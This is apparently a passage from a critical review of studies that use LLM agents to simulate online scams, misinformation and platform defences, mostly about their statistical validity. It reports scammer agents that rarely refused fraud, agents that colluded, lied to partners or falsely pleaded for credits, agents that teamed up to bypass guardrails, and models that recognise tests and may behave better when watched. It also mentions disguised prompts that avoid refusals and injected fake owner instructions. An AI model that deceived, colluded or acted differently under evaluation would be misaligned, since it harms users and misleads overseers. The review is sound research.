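None of this shows how many people would pay the scammers in the fraud study. The participants in these trials had agreed to take part in research, and Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments involved arguing for a policy, not stealing. The most useful missing experiment would put consenting people in the benign agents' place, with the same posts, the same scammer models and play money they could keep if they didn't give it away.

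### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Social scientists disagree more broadly about whether LLM agents can replace human subjects. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) are optimistic in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, citing earlier research in which a single LLM predicted the results of 70 social science experiments. The predictions correlated with the results of the published experiments at r = 0.85 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). For the unpublished experiments, which couldn't have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

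Sreedhar and colleagues had agents play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a pot that is then multiplied and shared equally. The agents reacted in the same direction as people, but often more strongly, to changes in the game's name, in whether players could see one another's contributions, and in whether everyone started with the same amount.

Errors of this kind can be large even when the correlation is high. If three treatments change human behaviour by 2, 4 and 6 points and the simulation gives 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every estimate is three times the real effect. The optimistic evidence therefore supports claims about the direction of an effect much better than claims about its size, and Sreedhar and colleagues say much the same when they recommend such simulations to policymakers. They also found that some human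 behaviour appeared only when the simulation allowed for it. For example, simulated students began to cheat on difficult assignments once they had a private room to talk in. Simulated scam victims who can't search for a sender's name may likewise lack a defence that people would use.

The critics check whether simulated individuals, as well as group totals, match human data. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a human experiment with hundreds of players in a network. In each round, a player either cooperated with all of their neighbours or defected. Defecting paid more if the neighbours cooperated. The researchers tried nine models, which produced very different levels of cooperation, and chose the one closest to the human data. In that model's simulation, cooperation fell early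 and then levelled off, as it had among the human players.

The individual agents were much less like people. On a regular grid, human players cooperated 36.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between players. The agents averaged 29.1% and varied less, with a standard deviation of 7 points. After defecting, agents on the grid also became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, the opposite of the human pattern.

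When players got new neighbours every round, the difference was even larger, with a standard deviation of 21 points for people and 5 for agents. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared these agents with imaginary players who cooperate at random at the average human rate. The random players matched the spread of human behaviour slightly better than the LLM agents did. Being given the correct average was an unfair advantage, but a model of human decisions should still do better than random choice. Making a fifth of the agents act at random improved the match in several respects, though the agents' decision rules remained unlike people's.

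Taillandier and colleagues call the general problem the micro-to-macro validity gap. Flaws in a model become flaws in each agent's behaviour and spread as the agents interact, yet the group's behaviour may still look plausible. Agent-based modelling has long had a related problem, which is that different individual rules can produce the same overall result. Researchers can read a programmed agent's rules and reject the unrealistic ones, but this is hard to do with an LLM because its rules are encoded in its weights.

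### Why a matching total isn't enough

Even if a simulation got the fraud rate right, it could still be wrong about what happens when a platform or a scammer changes something. Imagine two populations of 100 users. In the first, everyone has a 10% chance of paying each time a scammer approaches them. In the second, ten users always pay and the other 90 never do.

| Situation | Victims if everyone is equally susceptible | Victims if ten users always pay |
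|---|---|---|
| One approach to each user | 10 | 10 |
| Five approaches to each user | 41 | 10 |
| One approach to each user, after protecting the ten most susceptible | 9 | 0 |

A researcher who saw only the first row couldn't tell these populations apart. But limiting repeated approaches would help a lot in the first population and not at all in the second, while a programme for the most vulnerable users would help a lot in the second and not at all in the first.

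Real populations are somewhere in between. If fraud resembles the cooperation game, LLM agents are too similar to one another, which makes them closer to the first population than real people are. The simulations would then overestimate how many new victims scammers gain by approaching the same users again, and underestimate the benefit of helping the most susceptible users. This could affect the result for private coordination, since 41 of the 100 users heard from at least two of DeepSeek-R1's scammers. If susceptibility is concentrated in fewer users on real platforms than in the simulation, the later approaches would produce fewer additional victims, and the gap between the two conditions could be smaller.

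Ren and colleagues could easily check how concentrated susceptibility is among the simulated users by running the same 100 profiles several times and seeing whether the same agents pay each time. Taillandier and colleagues propose a further test, which replaces the LLM agents with programmed agents that make each choice as often as the LLM agents did but don't react to one another. If the overall results stay the same, the conversations between the LLM agents weren't contributing to them.

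### Agents modelled on 204 real people

One way to make simulated users more realistic is to base each one on a real person. Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) did this for *MOSAIC*, a social network simulation for studying misinformation. They surveyed 204 people about their backgrounds, hobbies, friendships and important life events, and built an agent from each person's answers. The people and the agents then reacted to the same 30 posts, a tenth of which were false news.

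| Average reactions per post | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 5.74 | 3.57 |
| Shares | 1.64 | 0.84 |
| Comments | 3.23 | 5.10 |

In Liu and colleagues' study, the agents wrote 58% more comments than people did and shared posts about half as often, which is a serious error in a simulation of how content spreads. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents closely mirror the people because the differences in likes and comments aren't statistically significant, but failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two groups are alike. The difference in shares is significant (p = 0.04), although a figure caption in the paper describes none of the three differences as significant.

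Each agent is modeled on a real person, so Liu and colleagues could have used their data to check whether each agent liked the same posts as its human counterpart. Instead, they compared averages for the whole group and for demographic groups. Those averages can't support the paper's claim that the agents accurately model individual engagement, just as a matching level of cooperation didn't show that the players were alike.

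In a separate simulation, Liu and colleagues found that false news got less engagement than true news. Earlier studies of people on social media had found that false news spreads faster and further. The simulation had nine times as many true posts as false ones, which by itself would produce more engagement with true news, so engagement per post is a fairer measure. These figures, which follow from the paper's totals for the runs without fact-checking, add up likes, shares and comments:

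| Model playing the users | Per true post | Per false post |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.2 |

After the correction, true posts still got three to five times as much engagement as false ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models less likely to share anything doubtful. If so, a misinformation simulation with users like these would probably understate how far a false story can spread. That doesn't necessarily apply to the thousand-account study, whose users run on a much smaller model. The choice of model again made a large difference. In the table, users played by DeepSeek-V3 engaged with true posts about 20 times as much as those played by GPT-4o.

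### When the victims are AI agents

Many of these objections don't apply if the simulated users represent AI assistants that shop, answer messages and make payments for their owners, because the simulated users then don't need to resemble people.

The lack of variety among simulated agents would also become realistic. If a million people use the same assistant, every copy has the same weaknesses, so a message that fools one may fool most of them. Scammers could test a message on their own copy before sending it to anyone.

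The question is then whether the simulated agent matches the deployed one, as Reid and colleagues advise. The benign agents in the fraud study would be a poor match for most assistants:

| | Benign agent in the fraud study | A plausible shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Act like a social media user with this personality | Carry out the owner's requests |
| Payments | Any amount, without approval | A spending limit, with the owner's approval above it |
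| Ways to check a seller | Ask other users | Search the web, read reviews, ask the owner |
| Randomness | Temperature of zero, so the model always picks the likeliest next word | Usually some, so the same message can get different replies |

The persona may be the most misleading of these differences. A model told to play a friendly 27-year-old may be more trusting than the same model told to protect its owner's money. Running the experiment with both prompts would show how much of the fraud rate comes from the role rather than the model. The difference in the last row could help scammers, because a message that an assistant rejects once might succeed on a second attempt.

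AI victims are also vulnerable in ways that people aren't. A private message can contain text that looks like an instruction from the assistant's owner, and the assistant might follow it where a person would just be puzzled. Anyone who can message the assistant can try this. The published scams use social persuasion, so a low fraud rate doesn't show that an assistant would resist fake instructions.

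A fair test of assistants would pair several scammer models with several victim models, because both kinds of model will change. The three victim models in the fraud study are already old, and the only one that resisted every private approach faced a scammer no more capable than itself. A platform would also host a mixture of assistants, and averaging their fraud rates could underestimate the fraud. Scammers in the study share a list of users who have paid, and scammers who did this on a real platform could soon learn to target the weakest model.

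## Do simulated attackers behave like deployed ones?

AI agents can end up harming people online in several ways. A person may direct them day to day, choosing targets and correcting mistakes, or may give them a harmful goal in a prompt and leave them to pursue it. Agents with legitimate tasks may also start coordinating against others without being asked, as in the Hugging Face incident of 2026. Both OASIS collusion studies test agents given a harmful goal in a prompt. In the fraud study, each scammer gets a prompt to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money, and nobody intervenes after that.

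### What it would take to simulate other attackers

A person writes the simulated scammers' prompt, but a real operator can stay involved after that. Someone watching Qwen-2.5-72B's scammers would soon notice them repeating completed steps, and could rewrite the prompt or switch to a better model. Leaving the operator out probably understates the harm, especially for weak models that lose track of the task. The operator may matter less for individual messages, since human editing added only two percentage points to the click rate of AI-written phishing emails.

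Researchers could measure the effect of human intervention by having a volunteer rewrite the simulated scammers' prompts at fixed intervals and comparing the results with unattended runs. The volunteer's time would need a limit, because one person can supervise ten agents much more closely than ten thousand.

To study uninstructed collusion, researchers would have to remove both the harmful goal and the statement that the agent belongs to a malicious group. The agents would need legitimate goals, such as selling goods, and some way to profit by colluding. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that a catalogue of risks can list collusion but can't show which interaction rules, information or mixtures of agents produce it. To find out, researchers would have to change these one at a time and repeat each condition.

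### Refusals in the fraud study

Ren and colleagues counted it as a refusal when a malicious agent stepped outside its permitted actions or chose to do nothing. Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing. The other models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ren and colleagues call the most conservative, refused in only 0.3% of cases. They conclude that safety training designed around single questions and answers doesn't carry over to agents acting on a platform.

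This count could miss a lot of reluctance, because an agent that posted harmless chat instead of scams would count as compliant. In the failure analysis, the judge model found that Claude 4 Sonnet strayed from the task in 13 of 31 samples and ignored its assigned role in six. For DeepSeek-R1, it found five and two such cases in 33 samples. Some of this may have been reluctance, or the model may have lost track of the task. The count could also include pauses and badly formatted actions unrelated to ethics.

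Refusals don't explain the low fraud rates either. The two smaller Llama models rarely refused, yet each defrauded only 2% of users, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-405B. None of the three succeeded in a private conversation. So Llama-3.1-405B might have done little damage even if it had never refused.

The prompt also makes the harmful purpose unusually obvious. A criminal could hide it, for example by telling the agent that it recruits customers for an investment firm. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments, two models always refused a secret tool when it was described as unfair, but often accepted it when the wording was neutral. A model that refuses in a simulation might still work for a criminal whose prompt hides the purpose.

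### Failed safeguards, fiction or a recognised test

A model may comply because its safeguards don't cover fraud by an agent, or because it takes the scene for fiction. Compliance with apparent fiction would be less worrying, since the same model might refuse if it believed that real people were about to lose money. A model may also recognise a safety test and behave better than it would elsewhere. These possibilities bias the result in different ways:

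| What the model does | If the scene looked more real | Bias in the simulated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Complies because its safeguards don't cover the task | It would still comply | None from this cause |
| Complies because it takes the scene for fiction | It would refuse more often | Too high |
| Holds back because it recognises a test | It would hold back less | Too low |

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. At least one of the scammer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found the model could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose.

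*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in six models. In all six, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models carry information about the difference, but not that they act on it.

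The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened test awareness inside models, which changed safety-related behaviour, but in different directions for different models. Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely when they say they are being tested. But when Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed such statements in the reasoning of open-weight models, the answers changed little. A blatantly harmful request may make a model both suspect a test and refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal, which could explain the last two findings.

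*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also describes a possible remedy from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which researchers have for DeepSeek-R1 but not for Claude.

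Test recognition can hardly have raised the refusal rate in the fraud study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused in only 0.3% of cases, so even if it always refused because it suspected a test, its refusal rate in deployment could be at most 0.3 points lower. The fictional setting could matter far more, because almost all of the compliance could in principle depend on it. Test recognition could still have reduced the effort models put into the fraud. That might partly explain why o4-mini, the most capable model in the study, defrauded so few people, but none of the results test this.

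An agent that complies only because it thinks the scenario is fictional might sometimes comply on a real platform too, because a criminal can tell it that its targets are simulated. But the agent would have to keep believing this while real people sent it photographs, complaints and bank references. Researchers could measure how much the belief matters by running the same scammers with ordinary prompts and with realistic account histories and payment screens. If refusals rose sharply in the realistic version, the current fraud rates would overestimate fraud by agents that don't know they are in a simulation.

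### Old models and an uneven trend

All the scammer models date from May 2025 or earlier, so applying the results to 2026 models means extrapolating from the loose link that Ren and colleagues found between capability and fraud. The slope of that link is very uncertain. In a straight-line fit to the 17 set-ups, R_pop rises by about 20 percentage points as the capability score goes from 0 to 1. Leaving out a single model, DeepSeek-R1, reduces that rise to about 12 points.

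The capability scale is also poorly suited to newer models. It rescales test scores relative to the models in an earlier report, and some of the tests were already close to their maximum. Four of the set-ups scored 98.2% on HumanEval, a coding test, but their fraud rates ranged from 3% for QwQ-32B to 41% for DeepSeek-R1. A newer model could score at most 1.8 points higher on this test, even if it were much better at deceiving people.

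Comparing models from the same developer with and without extended reasoning controls for some other differences between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defrauded 17% of users with extended reasoning and 10% without it, though a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Its conversation fraud rate was also higher with reasoning, at 64.0% against 52.9%. But QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, defrauded 3% of users, while Qwen-2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size, defrauded 4%.

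Newer models may be better at keeping to a plan, which would reduce the repetition and drift that limited many older ones as attackers. But better safety training could make them less effective in that role.

An average across models would be a poor guide to the risk, because criminals can choose which model they use. The 17 set-ups had an average R_pop of about 8%, but a fraudster who knew the results would pick DeepSeek-R1. If most 2026 models refused to commit fraud and one capable model didn't, the risk would depend on that one. Open-weight models matter especially, because their users can retrain them to remove safeguards.

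A rerun with current models should therefore include several open-weight ones and report the worst result as well as the average. It should also repeat the original pairing of DeepSeek-R1 with users run on Qwen-2.5-32B. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a change in the fraud rate came from the new models or from changes in the simulation software.

### Collusion without instructions

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe small, tightly controlled experiments in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a version of the paper introduced earlier as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Three of the experiments bear directly on uninstructed coordination or deception.

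| Experiment | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Three sellers offer identical goods for ten rounds | Rising or persistently high prices in 4 of 15 runs |
| Queue | Three agents compete for cheap computing time | One agent moved another ahead of the third in 4 of 6 trials |
| Relay | One drone passes map information to another | False reports in all 8 runs, 72 of 128 reports in total |

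In the pricing experiment, each unit costs a seller 10, and the seller with the lowest price wins the sale, so competition should push the price down towards 10. When the prompt gave only the rules and the goal of maximising profit, one of five runs showed what Huang and colleagues count as collusion. None of five did when the prompt also included advice to value long-term returns, and three of five did when it included both that advice and a patient, reward-seeking personality.

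Huang and colleagues suggest that personality affects how often sellers collude, but a difference as large as that between none and three out of five would occur by chance about one time in six. They also count any gradual rise in prices as collusion, even if prices stay close to cost. They write that collusion can emerge "without explicit coordination channels", but the sellers could send one another a public message in every round.

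The queue experiment shows how the rules of an environment can reward an alliance. Each agent needs six hours of computing for its first stage and four for its second, and only 20 cheap hours are available. After finishing a stage, an agent can move one other agent to the front of the queue. The first agent, A, never moved B, but B was already next in line, so this would have changed nothing. Moving C ahead led to the order A, C, A, C, which used up all 20 cheap hours. B then had $180 for a first stage that now cost $900.

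In some logs, agent A wrote that it was creating an ally. In others, it aimed to unsettle its competitors at no cost to itself, which is hostile but isn't collusion. When the move cost $80, the alliance ended after one exchange. This suggests the agents responded to incentives and had no fixed preference for working together.

The relay experiment had the most consistent result, but its prompt gave the agent a reason to lie, though it didn't tell it to. The prompt told both drones to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Only the relay drone could see the map. In an example run, it repeatedly described a square worth 1 as worth 2, so that the other drone would take it, and then took a square that was worth 2. It finished with 8 points and its partner with 4. The team's total of 12 was the highest possible, so the lies didn't lower the team's score and served both goals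 in the prompt.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether two agents could pass a secret number through ordinary messages while a third blocked anything that looked numerical. The prompt told the two agents to try, so the experiment tested their ability to collude rather than whether they would do so spontaneously. They failed in all ten runs. Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and ten failures are still compatible with an underlying success rate as high as 28%.

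### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents, built a much less restricted simulation. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each that ran for 15 days. The agents had jobs, long-term memories, more than 120 tools and a town hall where they could vote on new rules. Written rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, and the researchers gave no agent a harmful goal. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

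| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Verified false claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 7 |

Fortune (2026) reports that the whole Grok population died within four days. Euronews (2026) reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the company's paper reports 237. The paper counts only successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, so the two totals may use different definitions, or they may come from different runs.

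The false claims are more relevant to fraud than the crimes are. Agents told others that they had no computing credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, but the town's ledger showed that they still had some. Nobody had instructed them to make false appeals. The falsehoods may not have been deliberate, since an agent might have misremembered its balance.

Akkil and colleagues point out that the town without crime had the most verified deception. This is partly because its agents lived longer. Its ten Claude agents made 18 false claims over 15 days, or 0.12 per agent per day. The Grok agents made four in at most 40 agent-days, or at least 0.10 per agent per day, so the two rates were about the same.

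Attempts at collusion were common but rarely succeeded. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the records confirmed only two vote trades and no completed bribes. In one of the two trades, the recipient publicly rejected the deal and refunded the payment. Counting suspicious messages alone would have greatly overstated successful collusion.

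Akkil and colleagues also report "normative drift", in which agents behave differently when other models surround them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed one, all by the same agent. Copies of the same model also differed widely. Two Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 114 and 102 crimes, while a third committed three. With so much variation inside one town, comparing towns can't show how much the surrounding models affected an agent's behaviour.

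The company ran each set-up several times and says the general pattern held, but its paper gives figures for only one "representative" run of each. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is safer. The tools, which included functions called punch_agent and arson_building, may also have encouraged agents to treat the town as a game. A model might use these functions without being willing to harm anyone real.

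In September 2026, Emergence AI followed this with eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Angelo (2026) reports in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. Eight simulations across several models can show that this happens, but are too few to give a reliable rate for any one model. As in the earlier study, the company evaluated its own simulations, so an independent team would need to repeat them.

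### Behaviour over weeks

Emergence World covered far more time than the few hours of the fraud study, and crime totals in its towns diverged within the first week. Akkil and colleagues suggest that early behaviour could therefore predict how a group of agents will turn out. To test this, they would have to predict the outcomes of new runs from the first few days, before seeing the results.

Long simulations can also be hard to interpret. The running total of crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues say might reflect growing restraint within the group. Euronews reports that it levelled off once seven of the ten agents had died. Crimes per surviving agent would measure restraint better than the running total.

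Scammer agents left running for weeks might improve as they collected lessons from failed attempts, or they might gradually lose sight of their goal. Some evidence suggests that agents stick to instructions in the short term. Huang and colleagues gave trading agents a bad initial strategy and then showed them news that contradicted it. The agents changed course early in only one of 12 runs, even though they were supposed to prioritize protecting the user's money. But those runs lasted four or five rounds, too few to show much about how agents behave over weeks.

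Drift probably matters less for a criminal's agents than for agents that nobody supervises, because a criminal can wipe an agent's memory and restart it whenever its performance drops. Researchers could measure drift by running a fraud simulation for several weeks and replacing half of the scammers with fresh copies partway through. Both groups would then face the same users, so any difference in performance would come from the older scammers' accumulated experience and not from a change in the users.

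## Would the tested defences work on a real platform?

In the fraud study, Ren and colleagues tested three defences for the benign agents. They put warning labels on scam posts and in private chats, had a monitoring model ban suspicious accounts, and encouraged benign agents to warn one another. The table shows the fraud rates with and without each defence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without extended reasoning.

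| Defence | Model playing the scammers | R_pop | R_conv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 10% | 45.8% → 50.0% |
| Labels | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% → 8% | 52.9% → 46.2% |
| Bans | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 3% | 45.8% → 6.7% |
| Bans | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% → 2% | 52.9% → 16.7% |
| Shared warnings, all benign agents taking part | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 2% | 45.8% → 12.5% |

Bans and shared warnings removed most of the fraud, and labels removed much less. But some of these results are upper limits on what a real platform could achieve, because the simulation gave the defender help that no real platform gets. Ren and colleagues also report no defence against scammers run on DeepSeek-R1, which were the most successful in the study.

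The thousand-account study also tests labels and bans, along with advance warnings, which caution users before they see anything false. Ren and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving the numerical values. Labels reduced the harm most, followed by bans and then advance warnings.

### Labels that never miss

In both studies, the software labels every malicious post halfway through the run. It makes no mistakes because it already has a record of which accounts are malicious. A real platform has to find the malicious posts first, and will miss some and label some honest ones. In the thousand-account study, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are an upper bound. With these perfect labels, false stories spread more slowly and the malicious sellers' profits stopped rising.

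The wording of the label on false stories probably made it more effective in the simulation. The label advises users not to like, share or comment on the post, and the study measures harm by counting likes, reposts and favourable comments. People often ignore such advice, but the benign agents are language models trained to follow instructions, so they may have obeyed the label without changing their minds about the story.

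Advance warnings have a similar advantage in the simulation. The benign agents' prompt includes a paragraph of advice about checking sources and watching for emotional headlines. The model presumably processes this advice every time an agent acts, whereas a real user might see such a tip once and forget it.

The fraud study reuses the misinformation label for scam posts, so the label doesn't mention sending money, although a separate warning in private chats does. With scammers run by DeepSeek-V3, R_pop was 15% without labels and 10% with them, but a gap of five victims in a hundred would arise by chance about a third of the time. In other tables, the rate without labels is 11% or 12%, almost the same as the rate with them.

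The labels may also have appeared too late for a real benefit to show. In the experiment on population size, 13 of the 18 people defrauded by step 100 had already paid by step 50. At that pace, labels that stopped all fraud from the midpoint onwards would reduce the number of victims only from 15 to about 11. The result is therefore consistent both with labels that did nothing and with labels that worked perfectly once they appeared.

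With warning labels, the share of conversations that ended in fraud (R_conv) rose from 45.8% to 50.0%. This rise is far too small to show that scammers can adapt to warnings, though Ren and colleagues call it "a dangerous signal" that they can. The rates are consistent with 11 frauds in 24 conversations without labels and 10 in 20 with them. For counts like these, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 25 percentage points to a rise of about 34. When the scammers ran on Claude, the rate fell.

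R_conv could also rise without any adaptation by scammers, because labels may mostly deter cautious users who wouldn't have paid. Suppose the labels keep four people out of the original 24 conversations, and only one of the four would have paid. That leaves 10 frauds in 20 conversations, or 50%, even though one fewer person loses money. For any defence that changes who talks to scammers, the number of victims is a better measure than R_conv.

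### Community Notes on X

The best field evidence on warnings comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. Users propose notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and X displays a note if people with differing views find it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023. It compared each post that had a note displayed with a weighted average of posts that didn't, chosen to match its views, likes and reposts before the note appeared.

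Once a post had a note, it gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than expected. This is good evidence that warnings reduce the spread of false posts among real people as well as simulated ones. Over a post's whole life, though, reposts fell by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared.

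| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Slaughter and colleagues warn that posts that get notes quickly may differ in other ways from posts that get them slowly, but speed clearly matters a lot. If a step represents three minutes, the labels in a simulated 100-step run appear after two and a half hours. The simulator's formula gives a post of that age about 80% of its original recency score, so the recommender is still promoting the post when the label appears.

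Coverage also differs greatly. X displayed a note on only 16.9% of the posts that had one proposed. Slaughter and colleagues couldn't estimate the share for misleading posts in general. If it were also 16.9%, and posts with notes were no more popular than the rest, notes would cut total reposts of misleading content by about 2%.

Labelling only some false posts may also do harm, because readers may take the unlabelled ones to be true. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Slaughter and colleagues couldn't test for it, and it can't occur in a simulation that labels every malicious post. Labelling only half of the malicious posts would be an easy way to test whether simulated users trust the rest more.

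Other estimates of the effect of notes vary widely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. Some of the variation could come from differences in what researchers measure, since Slaughter and colleagues' estimate for reposts is 46% or 12% depending on when the count starts.

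X also ran a randomised test, in which notes made individual users 25–34% less likely to like or repost misinformation. The effect on total spread can be larger, because a post reaches the end of a chain only if each person along it reposts. If everyone reposts 30% less often, a chain of two reposts happens only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% as often. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened chains of reposts more than the drop in total reposts would explain.

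This pattern would make a good test for a simulator. Researchers could attach notes to simulated posts at realistic times and check whether reposts fall by nearly half, views fall by about an eighth, and chains get shorter. If a simulator passed, its predictions about other kinds of label would deserve some trust.

Some experiments with human volunteers also assume perfect labels. In one phase of *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024), people saw a mock feed in which every labelled post was false and every unlabelled post was true, and they reported only whether they would like, comment on or share a post. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, propose testing such changes on live platforms that outsiders can modify, such as Bluesky. Independent researchers can change Bluesky's feeds, apps and moderation services without the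 platform's cooperation, so they could test different warnings on scams that real users encounter.

None of this field evidence covers payments. A person who won't repost a dubious story may still send money to someone they have been talking to for weeks, so we can't infer the effect of warnings on fraud from the effect of notes on reposts.

### Bans by a monitoring model

The ban experiment is more realistic than the label experiment in that the defender has to find the scammers. DeepSeek-V3 summarises each account's public posts and comments, then classifies the account as fraudulent or not. Accounts classified as fraudulent can't act again.

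The fall in R_pop from 15% to 3% would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. Bans probably started earlier than labels, since about 11 of the 15 victims would normally have paid by the midpoint, so part of the bans' advantage over labels may come from timing.

Ren and colleagues measure the monitor's precision (the share of banned accounts that were malicious) and its recall (the share of malicious accounts that it caught). With DeepSeek-V3's scammers, precision was 1.0 and recall was 0.745. But they report in the appendix that the monitor missed about 10% of malicious accounts across ten runs, which implies a recall of about 0.9, and they don't explain the difference.

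The paper also describes a risk score with a threshold for bans, but the printed prompts call for a plain yes or no. A platform would need to adjust that threshold, because a stricter monitor catches more scammers but bans more honest people.

The monitor's task was fairly easy because each scammer starts with about 14 ready-made scam posts, which give it away. The benign account that Ren and colleagues use as an example posts about hiking and conservation. A real platform also has honest users who resemble scammers, such as a recruiter advertising remote jobs or somebody raising money for a vet's bill. Most wrongful bans would probably fall on these users, so a fair test of precision would have to include many of them.

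Simulated scammers can't replace a banned account, which also helps the defender. But a real platform can use evidence that the simulation lacks, such as user complaints and devices shared between accounts, so real detectors could be better than the simulated one.

In the thousand-account study, GPT-4 checks accounts every ten steps. Its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, falls from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. These figures are less impressive than they look because 900 of the 1,000 accounts are benign at the start. A detector that labelled every account benign would be right 90% of the time without catching anyone. Successful bans raise this baseline, which would reach 94.7% if half of the malicious accounts were banned.

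Accuracy also doesn't show whether a detector's mistakes are missed malicious accounts or wrongly banned honest users, a difference that would matter a lot to a platform. With the original mix of accounts, 94.7% accuracy means 53 errors, which could be all of one kind or all of the other.

### When attackers are rare

The monitor banned none of the 1,000 benign agents in the fraud simulation (100 in each of ten runs). Its true false-positive rate, the share of honest accounts it would ban, could still be above zero. If an error doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). Here the limit is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

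Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on the base rate, which is how common malicious accounts are before any detector is applied:

share of bans that are correct = (recall × p) / (recall × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the malicious share and f is the false-positive rate. The next table applies a recall of 0.745 and a false-positive rate of 0.3% to a platform with a million accounts. The last row uses the rough estimate from Meta's removal figures.

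| Malicious share | Malicious accounts banned | Honest accounts banned | Correct bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11, as in the fraud study | 67,727 | 2,727 | 96.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,450 | 2,970 | 71.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 745 | 2,997 | 19.9% |
| 1 in 2,200 | 339 | 2,999 | 10.1% |

In every row, the same detector bans about 3,000 honest users' accounts, but it catches fewer scammers as they become rarer. If one account in a thousand were malicious, four out of five banned accounts would belong to honest users.

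The true false-positive rate may be much lower than 0.3%, but ten runs are too few to establish that. If one account in a thousand is malicious, the rate would have to be below about one in 12,000 for 90% of bans to be correct. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 36,000 honest accounts with no wrongful bans.

The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 verdicts are independent. If every run used the same 100 profiles and the monitor judged each profile the same way every time, there would effectively be only 100 trials, and the upper limit would be 3%.

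Even if only 20% of the accounts a detector flags are scammers, it could still be useful for choosing which accounts a person should check, because a random search would find far fewer. The platform could also ask flagged users to confirm their identity instead of banning them. Both options would stop fraud more slowly than the automatic bans in the simulation, so R_pop would probably fall by less.

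### Users who warn one another

To test shared warnings, Ren and colleagues changed the prompts of some benign agents, which they call active participants, to encourage them to post a warning or message other users after losing money or recognising a scam. When every benign agent was an active participant, R_pop fell from 15% to 2%.

The benefit measured with full participation is also an upper limit, since no platform can make all its users follow an instruction. Many real victims are too ashamed to tell anyone. More encouragingly, Ren and colleagues report that the benefit was almost as large when half of the benign agents took part.

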